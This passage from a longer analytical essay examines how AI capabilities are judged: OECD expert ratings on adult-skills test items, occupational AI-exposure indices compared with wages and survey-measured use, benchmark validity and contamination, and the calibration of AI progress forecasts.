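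Part of this spread may reflect real progress in AI. A newer model's training data may describe more capable AI systems than GPT-4's did, and its ratings may differ for that reason. If so, the models' ratings answered different questions, as those of the OECD's numeracy experts had.

Researchers can make ratings less dependent on any one model or prompt. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines ratings from several models and prompts, and applies them to data on individual workers' tasks. Combining ratings should make the index more stable, but averaging does not remove an error that all the models make.

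Older ratings are also still in use. Eloundou and colleagues calculated the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* in 2023, and Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe them as a central input to the debate on the future of work.

### The OECD's exposure measure

The OECD's measure compares the levels a job requires on the nine capability scales with the levels at which the OECD rates AI. In a 2025 example, the OECD tentatively judged that a teacher needs level 5 in both language and social interaction to adapt lessons to students' different needs. It rated AI at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction, so AI falls two levels short in language and three in social interaction.

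The OECD's 2025 plan for setting the required levels for about 900 occupations was to survey job experts about a representative sample of occupations and tasks. It would then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend their answers to the rest. If the OECD followed this plan, most of the required levels are predictions from a smaller set of judgments, as in Frey and Osborne's study.

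*The OECD AI exposure measure* summarises the gaps in an AI Capability Gap index, where a lower number means higher exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the results for broad groups. Office and administrative support has the lowest gap, at 0.8, followed by production at 2.0 and food preparation and serving at 2.5. Community and social service occupations have the highest, at 6.4, followed by legal occupations and teaching, both at 5.8. The gap on a single five-level scale cannot exceed four levels, so the index presumably adds up gaps across scales.

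The results depend heavily on the ratings of AI, which date from November 2024. According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management would also become highly exposed. An outdated rating could therefore make programmers look much less exposed than clerks.

### How well the indices match each other and actual use

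The indices disagree even about whether exposure is concentrated in well-paid or badly paid jobs. The ILO brief reports how each one correlates with wages. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares six scores, three of them from Eloundou and colleagues, with the share of US workers in each occupation who use generative AI at work. The table also includes an index by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had crowd workers rate how suitable work is for machine learning, and one by Webb, who compared job tasks with patents.

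| Index | Correlation with wages | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | not compared |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Webb | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.21 (α), 0.63 (β), 0.70 (ζ) |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans matched use best, explaining 53% of the variation between occupations, even though its crowd workers had judged abilities before ChatGPT existed. In the table, the indices that give higher scores to well-paid jobs also match use better, so they may succeed partly by identifying well-paid office work. Testing them among occupations with similar pay would show how much they add to what pay already predicts.

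Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important activities of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used generative AI for. Use was highest in computing and professional jobs. Clerical workers used AI far less than expected from their exposure. Based on ζ, the predicted share of users among receptionists and information clerks was 54%, but only 8% used it. Among data entry keyers, the predicted share was 56% and the actual share was 27%.

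The opposite error also occurred for construction equipment operators, who had a predicted rate of 20% and an actual rate of 61%. The 61% may be partly due to chance, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

How much workers use AI does not prove how well it can perform their tasks, so a rating of its capabilities may be accurate even if use is low. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, rigid procedures or a lack of technical skills may keep clerks from using AI. An employer might also automate a clerk's tasks without the clerk using the system, which a survey of workers would miss.

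Occupation also explains only about 18% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, and the two indices that Bick and colleagues tested explain 8% and 9%.

Records of conversations with AI systems are another way to measure use. *Working with AI* (2025), for example, builds an occupational measure from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT, and found that the correlation across tasks was below 0.4 for every pair of the four sources.

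They attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers classify conversations. The text rarely reveals the user's occupation, so a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper may both be classified as editing documents. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified under that activity, although O*NET lists it for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A poor match between an index and chat records may therefore result from flaws in the records rather than in the index.

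### Exposure and employment

The US government now combines ratings with data on AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts occupations into four categories using three theoretical indices and two measures of Claude and Copilot use. According to TechInformed, the bureau warns that the categories do not distinguish automation from help for workers and are not employment forecasts.

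The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections are a poor test of the indices, because the bureau used the scores of Felten and colleagues, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI. A match between the projections and either index would therefore be partly circular evidence for that index.

Employment data provide an independent check on the ratings, but the evidence is mixed. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* links exposure to 5.5% fewer job postings in the second quarter of 2025. But *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank EIG, found little sign of job losses with any of five exposure measures.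 In December 2026, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reported that surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries did not point to widespread displacement, though early-career and low-skilled workers seemed to be at greater risk.

Even clear changes in employment would be hard to interpret, because an exposure score does not indicate whether demand for workers will rise or fall. Wealth Professional cites an economist's example of two kinds of work that AI can assist. Diagnostic imaging centres were hiring because cheaper services had increased demand, while demand for bookkeeping had declined.

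## Checking the judgments against what AI did

One PIAAC numeracy item shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. Most adults find it easy, but the experts on the OECD's panel gave AI their lowest rating on it. The packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to machines, though a system that could pick them out would have had no trouble counting them.

The low rating may well have been correct, but it is weak evidence of AI's numeracy, because a machine may answer wrongly due to a problem with vision. PIAAC's designers could assume that test-takers would recognise a wrapped bottle, so an adult's wrong answer points to a problem with counting.

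Some experts suggested listing the capabilities each item needs and then judging AI on each capability. The OECD decided against this because the experts would have had to agree on the list first. In 2021 it instead asked them which parts of an item AI could do, but few answered and the OECD dropped the question.

### What a machine's score means

The bottle item makes AI look less numerate than it is. Researchers who study AI evaluation worry more about tests that make it look more capable than it is. An adult who can work out a travel claim can probably also compare two phone contracts, because both tasks use the same skills. That inference depends on how people solve such problems. It requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group whose scores are compared. If AI works out the travel claim in a different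 way, its score on that item is no evidence that it can compare phone contracts.

José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in AI evaluation at the Universitat Politècnica de València, made this objection in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). He argued that human tests don't reliably measure the same thing in non-humans, or even in children, as they do in adults. Developers can also build a system for one test. For example, AI systems had learned to pass IQ tests in less and less time, but a system that excelled at one could do nothing else. He compared such results to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve problems but was picking up other cues.

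Hernández-Orallo also sat on the 2021 panel, where his average literacy rating was one of the two lowest. He called expert judgment a pragmatic alternative until better tests existed. But a panel that rates the items of a human test has the same problem as the test. Even if its ratings are correct, they show only which items AI can answer, not what else it can do.

In 2021 he could object that "AI solves A and B" usually meant that one system solved A and another solved B. That objection is weaker now, because general models have since taken tests in reading, mathematics and science without a separate system for each. The worry about shortcuts remains more relevant. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but may still fail when the wording of a problem changes slightly.

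### Rescoring questions by what they demand

Hernández-Orallo and others later developed something close to the two-stage rating that the OECD had turned down. Their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), provides rubrics for rating questions from 0 to 5+ on each of 18 demands, such as quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

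A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike accuracy, this estimate is meant not to depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the questions where that demand dominated. If a tester added many copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

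The method can also predict whether a model will succeed at a task. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however much it knows. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that such comparisons predicted success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models including GPT-4o. This is a good answer to the objection about measurement invariance. A machine's score can be informative even if the machine doesn't solve problems as people do, as long as its successes follow a pattern that carries over to new questions.

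The levels are still judgments. Five people rated a sample of questions and used the Delphi method to settle their differences. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is evidence of reliability. Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels have no ground truth, so the case for their validity depends on the predictions. The first version of the rubrics also covers only text, so it leaves out the bottles.

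Another difficulty is the human side of the comparison. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that "human level" often means the average of whoever was easy to recruit. They propose to define a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so a language model extrapolates from the people who took PISA and similar tests. This replaces a biased sample with a model's estimate, which could be checked only against subgroups within the existing data.

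### From the bar exam to paid work

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, depended heavily on the comparison group. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), traced that percentile to a comparison with February test-takers, many of whom had failed in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

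Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised two other objections in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). The first was that a model may have seen the questions in its training data. They cited a test on easy programming problems in which GPT-4 solved all ten from before its training cutoff and none of ten recent ones. The second was that even a score unaffected by this problem would show little about the profession, because practicing law is different from answering bar exam questions.

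Tests built on real work have since supported the second complaint and then made it partly outdated. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often human judges find the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, long after models had begun passing professional exams, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

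Exam scores were therefore a poor guide to how well AI could do paid work in 2025, and the 2.5% figure was itself exceeded within about a year. The index still depends on human judgment, but its judges compare finished pieces of work, whereas the OECD's experts had to imagine both the system and its answers.

### Panel ratings and direct runs

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. The OECD's experts had rated 16 of the science questions the year before. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 12 of those 16. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of the 12 and an average of 47% to the other. Of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed, they had rated two as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%. The OECD concluded that experts "can correctly assess" the state of the art.

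This is weaker support than it sounds. If every rating above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, but someone who had said Yes to everything would have been right about 12.

The comparison is also an imperfect check on the experts' ratings. The experts had rated a system that developers could adapt to the test, so a failure by GPT-3.5 does not prove a rating of 62% wrong. The OECD had taken the questions from published PISA examples from 2006 and 2015, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, and that could have raised its score.

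For whole subjects, the panels mostly rated AI on different tests from the ones the models took. The table shows the expert ratings beside GPT results from the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* for mathematics and its *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* for reading and science.

| Subject | Expert ratings | GPT-3.5 on PISA | GPT-4 on PISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80% of PIAAC literacy items solvable (2021) | 73% | 85% |
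| Science | 61% average confidence on PISA questions (2022) | 66% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 66% of PIAAC numeracy items solvable (2021–22) | 35% | 40% |

In reading and science, the experts' ratings were close to GPT-3.5's actual performance. In mathematics, where the experts had split into two camps, the ratings were far above it, and students, at 51%, did better than either model. The ratings therefore matched the results best where the experts agreed most, but three subjects are too few to establish a rule. The mathematics gap may also have arisen because the experts could assume a year of engineering work that nobody had done on GPT-3.5.

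The pessimists' numeracy ratings were closer to what an unadapted language model could do. The GPT runs do not show whether a team with USD 1 million could have built something much better in 2021.

### The forecasts for 2026

In 2016, three of the OECD's panellists, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, also predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026, so their predictions can now be checked. The OECD counted an item as within AI's ability if at least two of the three thought so. By that count, they expected AI to answer 91% of literacy items at Level 3 and 80% at Level 4 and above. For numeracy, the figures were 86% and 40%. These three had also been the panel's greatest sceptics about numeracy, and their 40% for 2026 was lower than the whole panel's figure for AI in 2016.

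In 2021, a majority of the 11 experts expected AI to solve every item on both tests by 2026. The four mathematics specialists each gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test, and their score was also 100%. The panel's 100% score reflects only the majority view, so many experts may have had doubts.

Nobody seems to have published a current model's results on the full set of PIAAC items, so the predictions can be checked only against similar tests.

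For literacy, the evidence favours the optimists. GPT-4 answered 85% of the PISA reading questions in 2023. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* found that it did considerably better on passages from admission tests than the high school and university students the tests were designed for. Models have improved a lot since then. The 80% forecast for the hardest items was probably too low, and 100% is probably about right.

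Numeracy is harder to check because many PIAAC items use pictures, maps and graphs. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 122 PISA questions that require an image. GPT-4o answered 71% of the English versions correctly. Spatial and geometric questions were the hardest, with error rates between 50% and 79% across languages. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, averaged around 85% on multiple-choice mathematics in Japan's national school test.

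Models still had trouble counting objects in pictures in these studies. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evaluations in which models recognised objects well but often miscounted five or more. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models had particular trouble when a picture contained several types of object. A 2025 model might therefore still have miscounted the bottles.

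All of these results come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, which solve research-level mathematics. The 40% forecast for the hardest numeracy items was almost certainly too low. The 100% forecast may be right, but the best models could still fail a few picture items, and only testing them on PIAAC would show whether they do.

### Calibration and the record of AI forecasts

A single forecast of 75% is hard to call right or wrong, but a set of such forecasts shows how well calibrated the forecaster is. The Brier score is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

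Suppose an expert rates four items at 75% and AI solves three:

Brier score = (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4 = 0.1875

The expert is perfectly calibrated, since AI solved three of the four items, or 75%. But a colleague who gave 100% to the three solved items and 0% to the other would score 0, because the colleague also knew which item AI would fail. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI's progress, and most of their misses have been underestimates. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

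The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency among specialists. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' Brier score on this question is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks, which makes this miss less likely to be bad luck.

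More recent forecasts were still too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the exception, erring slightly towards optimism. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

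The OECD's forecasters partly fit this pattern. The three forecasters in 2016 were too cautious about the hardest items, but the 2021 panel, which looked only five years ahead, was not.

### Errors about present systems

An expert could judge current AI well and still forecast its progress badly. Steinhardt's forecasters knew AI's score on MATH when they made their forecasts, so their error was entirely about how fast it would improve. The OECD's main ratings concern what AI can do now, so a bad forecast does not show that an expert would get those ratings wrong.

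A second study by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2025 and covering AI and biological risk, comes closer to testing judgments of the present. Most experts in the study predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests soon found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. The experts had answered before o3 came out, so some of their error was about the future. But because they placed the ability more than five years away when it was months away, they probably also misjudged the systems that existed when they answered.

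The 16 science questions are a more direct test, and the Brier score is a stricter measure than a count of right and wrong judgments. GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the questions, so someone who knew only that average and rated every question at 75% would have scored 0.1875. The experts misjudged three questions, so they could beat that score only if their other 13 ratings were roughly within 40 points of the outcome. For a solved question, a rating of 60% is slightly too low and 80% is easily high enough. The OECD describes the ratings of the solved questions as high, so the experts probably did beat the baseline, though 16 questions are too few to say by how much.

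Researchers can still get better evidence, because they can run open models from 2021 and the OECD has the ratings for all 113 PIAAC items. A team could adapt those models, using only techniques available in 2021 and keeping to the panel's limits on time and money, and then give them the test. Every item the models solved would prove that the experts who had answered No were wrong. Failures would leave some doubt, because another team might have done better.
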